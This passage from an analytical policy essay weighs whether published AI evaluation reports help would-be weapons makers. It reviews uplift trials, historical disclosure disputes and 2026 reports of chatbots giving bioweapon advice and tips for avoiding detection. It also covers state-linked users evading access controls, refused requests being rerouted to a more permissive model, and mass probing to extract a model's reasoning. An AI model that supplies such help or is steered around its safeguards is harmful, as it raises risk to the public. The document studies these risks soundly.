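3. It can reveal the threat to an expert who doesn't know about it.
4. It can reveal the threat to someone with no relevant skill.

He put Haiku at stage 1 and Sonnet at stage 2.

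At stage 2, knowing where to look is very valuable. Sonnet could produce most of the correct reasoning, but the ten biologists didn't know there was a danger to find. A publication that disclosed only that a danger exists might therefore help an attacker a lot, because the model could supply much of the biology. This is a serious problem for the argument that models make reports redundant, since a better model can make a hint more useful.

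But the gap between 28.5 and 80 probably overstates how much a hint helps. Esvelt had helped write the report, so he knew which tangents to avoid, and he acknowledges that his prompts may have leaked information. Someone who had read only one sentence in a system card would know far less. A better test would have included a third group of biologists who knew only the report's main conclusion. A clean version of that test is probably no longer possible for mirror bacteria, because newer models may have been trained on the report.

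The experiment, which Esvelt calls a case study, also involved only twelve people and one threat. All 43 people who wrote the report and an accompanying article had initially doubted that mirror bacteria could flourish in the wild, so this danger was unusually hard to see, and models may find others more easily. The version of Sonnet he used dates from October 2024, which is very old for this field. If current models have reached stage 3, an expert could discover such a threat without a hint, and a report that provided the hint would add much less.

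Most evaluation reports give less direction than the mirror bacteria report did, because they test whether models help with widely known kinds of weapons. The experiment is more relevant to reports on novel threats. Esvelt proposes that biologists who privately know of a danger test new models in secure settings, so that developers can add safeguards before a model reveals the danger widely.

### The chatbot transcripts of 2026

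In April 2026, the *New York Times* reported that experts had shared more than a dozen conversations in which chatbots gave detailed advice on biological weapons. The advice covered obtaining genetic material, modifying pathogens and releasing them in public, according to SFist, a San Francisco news site. Some chatbots also suggested ways to avoid detection.

David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, tested an unreleased chatbot for an AI company and said it was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". La Nación's *Bots de IA le explicaron a científicos cómo fabricar armas biológicas*, a Spanish version of the *Times* article, adds that the company introduced some safeguards after his tests, though he thought they were insufficient. Other conversations involved chatbots already available to the public.

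Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and didn't enable real-world harm. Futurism's *Frontier AI Models Giving Specific, Actionable Instructions to Perpetrate Bioterror Attack* quotes an Anthropic official who distinguished "plausible-sounding text" from what someone would need to act. Diario Financiero's *Cómo ChatGPT, Claude y Gemini entregaron a científicos instrucciones para crear armas* reports that the companies also said the transcripts lacked the detail needed to cause real harm.

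Even if every fact the chatbot gave was public, it had still chosen the facts and put them in order. It also raised points that Relman hadn't considered, although he is an expert who could have read the same literature. In their own reports, the companies seem to accept this distinction between public facts and how they are chosen and ordered. For example, Anthropic withheld the rubric from its virology trial, although the procedure was in the literature.

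The companies have a stronger case when they say that the answers weren't enough to act on. Nobody compared the experts' results with what they could have found without a chatbot, and the news reports don't mention anyone testing whether the instructions would work. LiFO's *Τα AI chatbots μπορούν να περιγράψουν πώς φτιάχνονται βιολογικά όπλα*, a Greek account of the story, says that one set of instructions was not fully accurate but that experts thought it could help someone with relevant knowledge. So the transcripts are good evidence that models can assemble information for an expert, but we can't infer much from them about how much the models raise anyone's chance of success.

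A July 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report has more to do with novices. According to The Decoder's summary, *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought high school biology students could follow. The Decoder considers it an open question whether chatbots create a new risk or just make existing information easier to find.

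The answer to that question has limited bearing on whether to publish an evaluation report. Either way, a malicious reader who could get a guide written at a high school level from a chatbot would have little use for a redacted sample question.

The press coverage also gave attackers some direction. The *Times* agreed to Relman's request not to name the pathogen, but the general finding soon appeared in Spanish and Greek. Far more people probably learned from these articles that chatbots might help with biological weapons than would learn it from a system card.

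### Refusals

The argument that models already supply what a report contains applies only to models that will answer the question. Refusals didn't seem to be much of an obstacle in Zhang, Knight and colleagues' trial, where 89.6% of participants who had access to models gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards. But some may have had difficulty and not mentioned it, and they were answering test questions, which are less likely to trigger a refusal than an open request for help with a weapon.

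Some developers have since become stricter. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of Anthropic's June 2026 models, thezvi complained that a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions sent users of Claude Fable 5 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic gives only vetted users fuller access to Claude Mythos 5's biological abilities.

In Anthropic's tests, however, the older Opus 4.8 still scored 47% on the Virology Capabilities Test, more than twice the expert average, compared with 56% for Mythos 5. Safeguards, rather than a lack of ability, would stop Opus 4.8 from helping with a dangerous request.

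Determined users sometimes get past such controls. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report that between December 2025 and August 2026 Anthropic disrupted five potential cases of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Two involved research that makes dangerous viruses more potent or transmissible. Anthropic didn't think the cases showed that an attack was imminent, but concluded that state actors of concern "routinely evade our access controls".

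Readers can learn different amounts from the models, even when they all use the same company's products. A state-linked researcher who evades the controls may get nearly everything the model can provide, while a novice who gives up after a refusal gets much less. A report that printed answers from a version without safeguards would mainly help the novice, though the novice would also be least able to use the answers.

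### The lag of open-weight models

Refusals matter less once someone releases an open-weight model of similar ability. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The average gap on the index it used, which combines results from many tests, was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months.

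Open-weight models can take longer to reach a particular level of ability. GPT-5, which OpenAI initially treated as high-risk in biology, came out in August 2025 and scored 150.0 on the index. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out about eight months later, in April 2026, and scored 151.6. The uncertainty ranges for the two scores overlap heavily, so the models were roughly level in general ability.

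The lag also depends on the subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities as of October 2026. The general index doesn't measure biology separately, so an open-weight model that matches GPT-5 on the index could be considerably better or worse than GPT-5 at virology.

These estimates suggest that some of what a report adds is temporary. If a system card revealed something useful that only a protected model could otherwise provide, an open-weight model might provide the same thing within a year. Delaying publication of that passage could prevent most of the harm, and the Frontier Model Forum's suggested limit of 12 months for keeping some vulnerabilities private seems about right. A delay would help less with a list of model mistakes that experts have checked, because open-weight models may keep making those mistakes even after they match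 today's closed models on general tests.

### Errors a novice can't detect

Both closed and open-weight models make mistakes that are hard to spot. Experts who tested Claude Mythos 5 on chemistry found that it presented figures with equal confidence whether it had taken them from a source, estimated them from other figures or made them up. The only way to tell was to work out the figures independently, which a trained chemist might do but most novices couldn't.

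Novices often don't realize when they have a wrong answer, either, and models help only somewhat. In Zhang, Knight and colleagues' trial, 83% of participants with models tried to check what the models told them. Yet when participants with models said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those with only the internet.

Even experts may overestimate how much a model helps them in unfamiliar subjects. Several people who red-teamed Claude Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least. One cautioned that this might be partly because users find it harder to recognize errors outside their own field.

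The best remaining argument that a report can add to what a capable model supplies is that it can identify the model's errors. A reader who already has a hundred plausible suggestions from a chatbot would benefit more from knowing which ones experts had found to be wrong than from getting another. A detailed rubric or a worked explanation of a model's technical mistakes could provide that information.

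Most published descriptions of failures are much less useful. Anthropic's cards mention arithmetic errors, overcomplicated designs and invented citations, but a reader who knows this still doesn't know which number in a particular answer is wrong. Regular users will also have noticed some of these problems themselves. The general warning may save an attacker some wasted effort, but it can't replace an expert who checks the work.

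### When a model has already read the report

Published reports can also add to the information users can later get from models. Developers train models on large amounts of public text, and many models can search the web, which may let them use a report on the day it comes out. This gives the report a much larger audience, because someone who would never open a 200-page system card might still get a passage from it when they ask a model a question.

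In Esvelt's experiment, most participants got one point about mirror bacteria right, and he suggests that the model may have learned it from the 2010 magazine article. If so, a single popular article influenced a model's answers 14 years later. But a report is a tiny fraction of a model's training data, and a model won't necessarily learn or repeat any given passage.

Published test questions can also spoil trials with human participants. In a trial by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, a few participants found the exact questions from two public tests online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of those tests early.

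Training on reports also makes it harder to measure what a report adds. If the model has already learned the report's contents, comparing people with and without the report will show little or no difference, even if publishing it made attackers more capable. Let $M_0$ be a model that has never had access to the report and $M_R$ the same model after learning from it. The total effect of publication is then

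$$p(B+M_R+R) - p(B+M_0)$$

In the engine example, 50 beginners in 100 succeeded with the original model, and 52 succeeded when they also had the report. Suppose the next version of the model learns the warning about the gasket from the report and is otherwise no better. Then 52 beginners would succeed with the new model alone. A trial with that model would show no benefit from the report, even though the two extra successes happened only because the laboratory published it.

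## What novices, mid-tier groups and state programs could do with a report

How much a report could help novices, mid-tier groups and state programs depends on what each lacks, and the evidence about that is uneven. Two teams have watched novices work in real laboratories. Nobody seems to have published a similar trial with trained groups, so most evidence about them and about state programs comes from history and from what AI companies see on their own platforms.

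### Novices at the laboratory bench

Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, ran the largest laboratory trial so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people spent eight weeks on tasks that included growing cells and assembling DNA. The tasks resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus in the trial doesn't cause disease. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques. All could search the internet, and about half, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

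The researchers provided a well-equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. Participants had to find a method and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 people without them (6.6%). A difference of one person is very weak evidence about whether models help. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed with the internet alone and 40.4% with models.

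People with AI models did tend to get further before they failed, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet-only group, and they finished about six days sooner. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical analysis and estimated that access to AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models of mid-2025 may have made no difference or even lowered the chance of success, but they probably didn't triple it.

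Many more novices should have succeeded if a lack of written information had been their main obstacle. They had the open scientific literature, and half of them also had models that would explain it and answer questions for 156 hours. A few more pages like those in developers' system cards would probably not have made much difference.

Practical skill was also only part of the problem. Growing cells depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, which people usually learn from a supervisor. Hong and colleagues expected this task to be hard, but more than half of the people with only the internet managed it. Participants did much worse at assembling DNA, although that task starts at a computer, with analyzing sequences and choosing the right parts. People with models made their first requests for materials sooner, but the models often gave them wrong sequences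 and materials, so they got those requests right about as often as everyone else.

The trial shows only that novices did badly with the information they found, not that they can't use written information. A correct written answer might well have helped them. A carelessly published answer key could therefore still be useful to them, but a typical threat model, in which a small group would struggle with laboratory technique, would not.

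Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may convey some laboratory skills better than text. This is another reason to doubt that novices would learn much from a system card, which is even less like a demonstration than a chatbot is.

The trial's own paper is also an evaluation report. It describes the tasks, what counted as success, which resources participants liked and where they got stuck. A novice who read it would learn to watch videos and to distrust a model's DNA sequences, both of which they could easily discover without it. Before publication, an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks and approved the paper. Two of the trial's funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on the board, so the board wasn't fully independent.

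### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government laboratory. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein, a task that takes about three days. Five used only the internet, and the other five also used o1, an OpenAI model.

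On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favor would occur about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, the paper gives totals of four with the model and three without, but its description of the second attempts implies that the total without the model was only two.

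The researchers also helped participants who got stuck, so it is hard to say what anyone would have achieved alone. They had wanted a task that almost nobody could do without AI, and concluded that this one was too easy.

Their observations are more informative than the totals. An earlier model they tried in preparation kept telling people to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. The version of o1 they used in the trial avoided this, but its answers were often so detailed that reading them slowed people down. A report would have both weaknesses, because its writers can't see the reader's equipment and a longer report takes longer to search.

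### Why the novice trials don't settle the question

Both trials were easier in some ways than an attacker's work would be. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants worked on separate tasks instead of one continuous project. Succeeding in the trial therefore took much less ability than setting up a laboratory and finishing a dangerous project would.

In other ways an attacker would have it easier. Participants could work only during four-hour sessions, and they couldn't ask anyone for help, even on a forum. Someone with a year to spare and a friend who studied biology might do considerably better.

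The larger trial also had too few successes to be very sensitive. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completing the core tasks.

The trial's most serious limitation is probably the age of its models. Companies launched four new leading models while it was running, according to METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models and took part in the work. Models have improved a lot since then, and nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models. METR would like such trials about twice a year. This one cost $1.9 million, about as much as a good benchmark, but took a team of four more than a year.

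Participants may also have used the models badly. About 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model identify what has gone wrong. It's unclear whether the elicitation advice in a report would have helped. Everyone had already had four hours of training in how to use models, and people who used them more, or uploaded more images, weren't clearly more likely to grow cells successfully. But that comparison isn't a fair test of good advice, because people who are struggling may also ask more questions.

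The trial had limits, but it surprised most of the experts and skilled forecasters who had tried to predict its outcome, and several lowered their estimates of the risk, according to METR. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift.

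That answer gives a rough idea of how much of the risk they attribute to novices. Suppose novices account for a share $f$ of the current risk, and a fivefold uplift makes their part five times as large and changes nothing else. Then

$$5f + (1-f) = 2$$

and $f$ is 25%. Such a result would presumably also make forecasters more worried about skilled people with AI, in which case the share they had in mind for novices would be smaller.

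### Novices and cyberattacks

A cyberattack doesn't require a laboratory, so practical skill is less of an obstacle. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on misuse of its own models, describes people attacking many victims, which until recently would have taken a skilled team. One attacker was a political activist who used stolen access to AI models. Software that lets a model carry out the stages of an attack is free to download.

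In the worked example, novices as a group gained little if hardly any of them could apply what they read. In cybersecurity, many more novices can apply what they read, because the model carries out much of the attack. But an attacker who can download free software for directing a model has little reason to read how evaluators directed theirs.

Anthropic found that one of the attackers it linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters seemed to collect reports of software flaws while studying specific targets. Researchers write these reports for companies that pay people to find weaknesses in their systems, and they are useful to an attacker because they concern a named company. An evaluation report would be similarly useful if it disclosed an unrepaired flaw in a real system, but an attacker can't learn how to break into a particular company from a model's score on practice targets.

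### Aum Shinrikyo and mid-tier groups

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, is the best-known mid-tier group in the history of biological and chemical weapons. In the early 1990s it had members with science degrees, plenty of money and its own laboratories, and it tried to make both kinds of weapon.

Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks apparently killed nobody, but its chemists made a nerve agent that members released on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen people.

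Later genetic tests showed that the bacteria in one of the biological attacks were a veterinary vaccine strain that couldn't have caused serious illness. It isn't clear whether the people responsible knew this. If they didn't, a document from experts they trusted might have stopped them from wasting years on it, but no document would have solved the problem if they knew and couldn't get anything more dangerous. Any claim about what a report would do for a group like this is similarly uncertain, because outsiders rarely know which obstacle stopped it.

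Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed former Aum members in prison and concluded that the group's rigid hierarchy helped it start weapons programs but distorted how it developed and assessed them. A public report could hardly have fixed that, since leaders who punish bad news won't get better information just because experts have published it.

### How much know-how a document can carry

Scholars who study weapons programs have long argued that written instructions are a poor substitute for tacit knowledge. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compared several programs and found that success depended on specialists who had worked together for years and could learn from one another. Secrecy made that learning harder because people in a covert program can't talk freely. She describes a Soviet plant that needed years to reproduce a weapon a Soviet institute had already developed, even with the institute's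 documents and help from its staff.

If complete internal documents and expert visitors weren't enough, a redacted public summary wouldn't be either.

Kathleen Vogel reached a similar conclusion by studying how scientists in 2002 made a virus from published sequence data. Other biologists could read the paper, but part of the work relied on a craft skill that even experienced people in the laboratory found hard to reproduce.

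*Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) treats it as a myth that the growth of amateur biology would give terrorists the knowledge, tools and equipment they need. People had been predicting this since at least 2003, when a widely read article announced that the home molecular laboratory was "not far off". The weapons expert Jonathan Tucker also expected commercial kits to make the necessary tools easier for amateurs to get.

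Most of this research predates capable AI models, so it may apply less well now. A group no longer needs an experienced person in the room if it can learn what went wrong from someone on a video call or from a model that can examine a photograph. It might also pay a contract laboratory to do the difficult part, since some of these companies run experiments for customers who never visit.

Novices who had only the internet succeeded at growing cells, which gives the objection some support. At least one skill that experts regarded as tacit was easier to learn from public sources than they had thought.

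Computer skills are becoming less of an obstacle too. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), a survey of developments by a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that AI agents can now write, run and correct the code for biological design tools when a researcher gives them general directions. A small group might therefore manage without a programmer. However, the people NTI interviewed said safeguards often hindered even legitimate work.

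Contract laboratories could make written information more valuable. A group that hires a company to run its experiments relies less on its own laboratory skills and mainly needs to know exactly what to order, so a precise specification from experts would be much more useful to it. But a contract laboratory may ask what an order is for, refuse suspicious customers and keep records, so using one creates a new risk of being caught.

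Anthropic's threat report describes another way to fill a gap in skills. Weapons developers in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers while working on guided weapons. Anthropic blocked many of their requests, but not all. They test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and went back to Claude within hours to find out why.

An evaluation report couldn't have explained that failure, because its authors would have known nothing about the rocket. In biology, a small group with no senior specialist would get more from something like the list of critical failures that Anthropic withheld from its virology trial.

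### The missing trials with trained people

Trained people may also get more out of AI than novices, since they can ask better questions and notice some of its mistakes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites an early OpenAI trial in which 100 people answered questions about creating biological threats. With GPT-4, biologists with doctorates gained 0.88 points out of 10 for accuracy, and students gained 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, and GPT-4 is now very old.

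METR notes that the Active Site trial addressed only one threat, a novice using AI to do laboratory work. Trials with expert teams are harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and success is harder to define in original research than in an established procedure. Studying more dangerous work also requires closer oversight. So the best experiments are on novices, although groups with some training seem more likely to benefit from a report.

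### State programs

The United States made biological weapons until 1969, and the Soviet Union ran a much larger secret program for years after signing the 1972 treaty that banned them. Neither needed an AI evaluation report to learn which obstacles mattered. According to Anthropic, the Soviet organization Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science.

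Some governments start below that level. One with money but no experienced weapons scientists is closer to a very rich mid-tier group, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's research suggests that it would struggle for years even with good documents. It might find an expert's list of common failures as useful as a smaller group would, and it would have more people to act on it.

Anthropic's five biological cases show what state-linked scientists wanted from a model. In one, a customer of a Claude reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour, including the hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plans. In another, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on a dangerous virus. Anthropic's filters had limited the researcher to some of its weakest models, and the company thought the help was mostly clerical.

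These people already had training, laboratories and a research question. They used AI to save time on reading, analysis and writing, and a report can't do any of those for them.

The cases are also ambiguous evidence about weapons. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm. It searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the cases before publication and called them "chilling". Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* (2026) quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, who was more cautious and called it "an incredibly nuanced situation".

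In Google's much less ambiguous example from the same article, someone asked its Gemini model for a complete technical guide to making weaponized biological agents. Anthropic regards such open requests as a sign that a person isn't very sophisticated, since capable actors can present their work as ordinary science. A system card wouldn't give this person the complete guide they want.

### Could a report tell a government which model to use?

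Scores and refusal rates might help a state program choose a model, but Anthropic's first biological case suggests that such actors can get this information themselves. The operators of a service for life scientists noticed which requests Claude refused and, after testing the arrangement, had a competitor's more permissive model answer them. A published comparison of refusal rates might have saved them some of that work, but they couldn't have learned from it how each model would respond to their own customers' requests.

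Better-funded organizations can test models on a much larger scale. In a case unrelated to biology, an AI laboratory sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to see which would make it reveal its reasoning.

None of Anthropic's accounts of the five biological cases mentions anyone consulting an evaluation report. This is weak evidence that no one did, because Anthropic can see what people do with Claude but not what they read elsewhere.

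Reports could be more informative about models that outsiders can't test. A government whose scientists can't access Claude Mythos 5 could learn from its system card how much better it is than the models they already use, and decide how much to spend on gaining access or building something similar. The system card would still be one source among many, because companies advertise the abilities of their new models and journalists write about them. Anthropic found no biological misuse of its Fable or Mythos models.

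A threat report might reveal more than a system card about how a company catches people. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries in its biological cases. It said it was also withholding the specific biological agents, although it named the virus in the first case. It wanted to help other developers and governments recognize similar activity, but a state-linked reader could learn from the same cases which kinds of behavior had attracted attention.

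### Powerful actors, weak actors and the hardest step

Sandberg and Nelson's multi-step model is another way to compare these classes. In the model, an actor's chance of completing each step of a biological attack rises with its power along an S-shaped curve, so extra power makes little difference to the weakest and strongest actors but a large difference to those in between. The number of actors falls steeply as power rises.

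If $s(x)$ is the chance that an actor with power $x$ completes a step, and there are $n$ equally hard steps, then the expected number of successes by actors with that power is proportional to

$$x^{-\alpha} \, s(x)^n$$

where a larger $\alpha$ means that powerful actors are rarer. The first part of the expression favors weak actors and the second favors powerful ones, especially when there are many steps.

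If a report works like a small increase in power, the S-shaped curve gives some support to the idea that mid-tier groups gain most. But a report usually helps with one particular obstacle, and in the model, the hardest step limits an actor most when the steps are unequally hard.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group has a 90% chance of completing each of four steps in a project and a 1% chance of completing the fifth. Its chance of finishing the project is about 0.66%. A report that made one of the easy steps certain would raise this to about 0.73%. A report that raised the chance of completing the hard step from 1% to 2% would double the original chance of finishing, to about 1.3%.

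A report that helps with four-fifths of a project may still add almost nothing if it doesn't help with the hardest step. For many novices, that step probably involves getting materials and doing laboratory work, and a report helps little with either. A mid-tier group is more likely to be stuck on one technical problem that an expert could explain in a page, while an established state program can hire that expert.

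The model simplifies by giving each actor one level of power across all fields. Aum had chemists who could make a nerve agent, but its biologists couldn't make a working weapon. A passage about a biological problem might have helped Aum more than it would have helped a group with the same overall resources but better biologists.

### Which readers gain most

For biological weapons, an individual mid-tier group probably gains the most from a report. Governments without experienced weapons scientists may gain about as much. Novices and established state programs gain much less, and it is hard to say which gains the least.

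The most certain part of this ranking is the low position of established state programs. Their scientists can read the same literature as the people who write the reports, test models themselves and try ideas in a laboratory. The main exception is information about models they can't access.

The evidence on what novices could do is fairly firm for the models of mid-2025 and less so for current ones. Only about 6% of people in the Active Site trial completed the core tasks, even with a laboratory and materials provided. In the worked example, novices had a 2% chance of being able to apply a report's contents. That now looks too high for a complete biological weapons project, though a determined novice could spend far longer on it than the trial's eight weeks. If the true figure is much lower, mid-tier groups gain more from a report than novices do, both individually and in total. Novices could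 do more if better models guided them through steps that currently stop them, or if a report included finished instructions.

The argument for ranking mid-tier groups first rests mostly on reasoning. The ranking fits Shevlane and Dafoe's framework and the small difference between biologists and students in OpenAI's trial, but no experiment has tested it. Aum is a single case from thirty years ago, and its failures had several causes. The order could easily be different in cybersecurity, because a novice with a capable model can already do things that used to take a skilled team.

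## What earlier disputes over publication show

Officials, editors and researchers argued about dangerous publications long before anyone tested an AI model. In several of these disputes the authors had started from public facts, so the question was whether combining or testing those facts had produced something new.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon from public sources. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment, after the analysts' term for whichever state got the bomb next. A third physicist joined the next year. By April 1967, after about three person-years of work, the physicists had a design they considered credible.

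According to the National Security Archive (2025), which obtains and publishes declassified documents, the scientists who built the first bomb hadn't been sure it was possible. The young physicists knew it was, and they had two decades of open literature on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors. One source they later named was a 1960 policy report about the danger of more countries getting nuclear weapons. So a report written as a warning gave the designers some clues, though nobody has said how much it helped.

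The laboratory also tried to keep its own experts from revealing information. The physicists could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because a committee member's facial expression might have revealed whether an idea was good. Expert graders give the same kind of feedback when they mark an answer right or wrong.

It's unclear whether the design would have worked. A weapons designer at the laboratory told the physicists that their bomb would have been "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima", and a State Department notice called the design workable. *Protecting Sensitive Information* (Boyd, 2011) uses the experiment to show how much people can achieve with open sources. But Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear secrecy, points out in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* that the laboratory's reviewers ran more detailed calculations that disagreed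 with the physicists' numbers, and that they thought confidence in the predicted explosion was unwarranted. He found no evidence that the design was a success. The documents released since then have too many deletions to settle the matter.

The designers weren't typical readers, either. The experiment's editor, James Frank, doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these three were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. They also produced only a paper design. They estimated in their report that a plant to make the nuclear material would cost about $60 million and need several hundred staff.

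The laboratory classified everything about the experiment except that the physicists had used only open sources and that they had succeeded. National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003) dates the first partial release of the summary report to 1995. The government's reviewers cut most of the design and the whole bibliography from it. Every item in the bibliography was public, so the reviewers apparently thought the selection itself was sensitive. This is only moderate support for the cautious view, because reviewers can be overcautious. In a second report on the experiment, they seem to have deleted things that the government had already released in the first.

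Nobody has documented any misuse of the design, but outsiders never had it.

An earlier case offers better evidence of how a foreign government used a public report. In August 1945 the United States published the Smyth Report, an unclassified history of its atomic bomb project, after officials judged that it revealed nothing vital. The physicist Leo Szilard thought it clearly showed other nations which approach to take. Boyd cites the historian Michael Gordin, who argues that the report was perhaps the Soviet bomb program's most important single source of American information. Soviet research institutes received 30,000 translated copies. Gordin thinks the Soviets would have had to write their own guidebook without it.

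So a state program with excellent scientists can learn from a public overview. But the Smyth Report came out when almost nothing else on the subject was public, while a government that reads a system card today can already draw on far more public information.

### A student's map of the fiber-optic network

Sean Gorman, a doctoral student at George Mason University, mapped American businesses and the fiber-optic cables that connect them. According to Blumenfeld's (2003) report in the *Washington Post*, Gorman found all of the material on the internet, and none of it was classified. He then used mathematical formulas to look for critical links. The cable locations were already public, but the choke points came from his analysis.

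Defenders hadn't known about some of these weaknesses. When Gorman showed his work to technology executives from large financial companies, he clicked on a single cable running into a Manhattan office and brought up the names of 25 telecommunications providers. The executives suggested that he not leave the building with his laptop. They were surprised by how much their systems depended on one another and decided to hold an exercise simulating an attack.

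Richard Clarke, who had recently led cyberterrorism policy at the White House, said Gorman should get his grade and then burn the dissertation. An official at the Department of Homeland Security called the project a "cookbook" for exploiting the country's weaknesses. Michael Vatis, who had run the government's center for protecting infrastructure, worried about the time between exposing a weakness and repairing it, but he didn't think secrecy was a winning strategy. Gorman told Fox News, in *Student Demonstrates That Some Information Is Too Much*, that his dissertation wasn't a playbook for terrorists.

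The university decided that Gorman would publish only his most general findings, and the *Post* agreed not to print his results. According to Rappaport, in *On the Map*, he told the department that he could put the more sensitive material in a separate report. In 2006 Gorman and two professors founded a mapping company, and the department became one of its main clients.

Twelve years later, specialists were still working on a similar problem, although the sources were public and a skeptic would expect somebody else to have made the same map soon afterwards. *InterTubes* (Durairajan, Barford and colleagues, 2015) mapped the American long-distance network from companies' published maps and public records such as permits and environmental studies. The map had 273 cities and other nodes, 2,411 links and 542 conduits, many of which several companies shared. Barford told the *New York Times* that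 the project had taken four years, and that people in the field assumed somebody knew where the weak points were until they found out that nobody did. The Gipster's blog post *The Cyberthreat Under the Street* (2015) reproduces the *Times* article.

This is the best evidence among these cases that compiling public information can reveal something that wasn't already public. The evidence is weakened by the fact that companies were already selling fiber maps, so an attacker with money might have bought some of the same information.

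Durairajan and colleagues explained their method step by step, printed the finished map, and said anyone could repeat the work for another region with similar records. They offered the underlying data through a Homeland Security website, which Barford said was open only to approved researchers. This restriction slows down an attacker who wants precise data, but it doesn't stop one willing to spend a few years collecting it.

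Nobody seems to have linked an attack to either map. The *Times* article describes 16 cable-cutting incidents in the San Francisco Bay Area over about a year, some of which left people unable to call emergency services. It doesn't mention the attackers using a map, and they may not have needed a national one to find local cables.

### The milk supply paper

In 2005, Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University modeled what would happen if terrorists put a toxin into the American milk supply, and recommended ways to prevent it. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* planned to publish their paper in late May but waited about a month because the Department of Health and Human Services objected.

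The official who wrote to the academy called the paper a "roadmap for terrorists", the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported in *Federal officials fail at attempt to veil botulism report* (2005). HealthDay's *Bioterrorists Could Poison Milk Supply With Botulism* quotes more of the letter, which complained that the paper gave very detailed information about weak points and very precise information about doses. A department spokesman later objected to the information "being packaged the way it was".

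Bruce Alberts, the academy's president, defended publication in an editorial, *Modeling attacks on the food supply* (2005). The Los Angeles Times, in *Study Shows How Terrorists Could Use Milk to Kill*, quotes his statement there that the paper contained nothing important to a terrorist that wasn't already on the web. He also argued that other scientists could correct and improve an open analysis, and that limiting access to a few officials would keep the results from many people who could use them. The journal had given the paper a special security review, and *Bioterror paper gets online* (Check, 2005) reports that the journal made no substantive changes. The department couldn't block the paper because the research wasn't classified.

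Boyd calls Alberts's defense spurious, because thinking of the attack is an important part of any plot and harmless facts can become sensitive when combined. Alberts and the department could both have been right, since he was talking about the individual facts and the department was talking about how the researchers had combined them.

Alberts's position has a tension in it, though, because if the paper was valuable to defenders, it must have contained something they couldn't easily find on the web. It modeled how much harm an attack would do and which precautions would reduce that harm. Defenders need both estimates to decide what to spend money on. A terrorist could manage without them, but an estimate of the damage might still help one choose between plans.

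The department weakened its case by objecting so late. Wein had briefed senior officials and dairy representatives the previous fall, and when the officials didn't follow up, he assumed they had no objection. The National Academies' *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply* notes that he also described the scenario in a newspaper essay in May 2005. The basic idea was therefore public before the paper came out.

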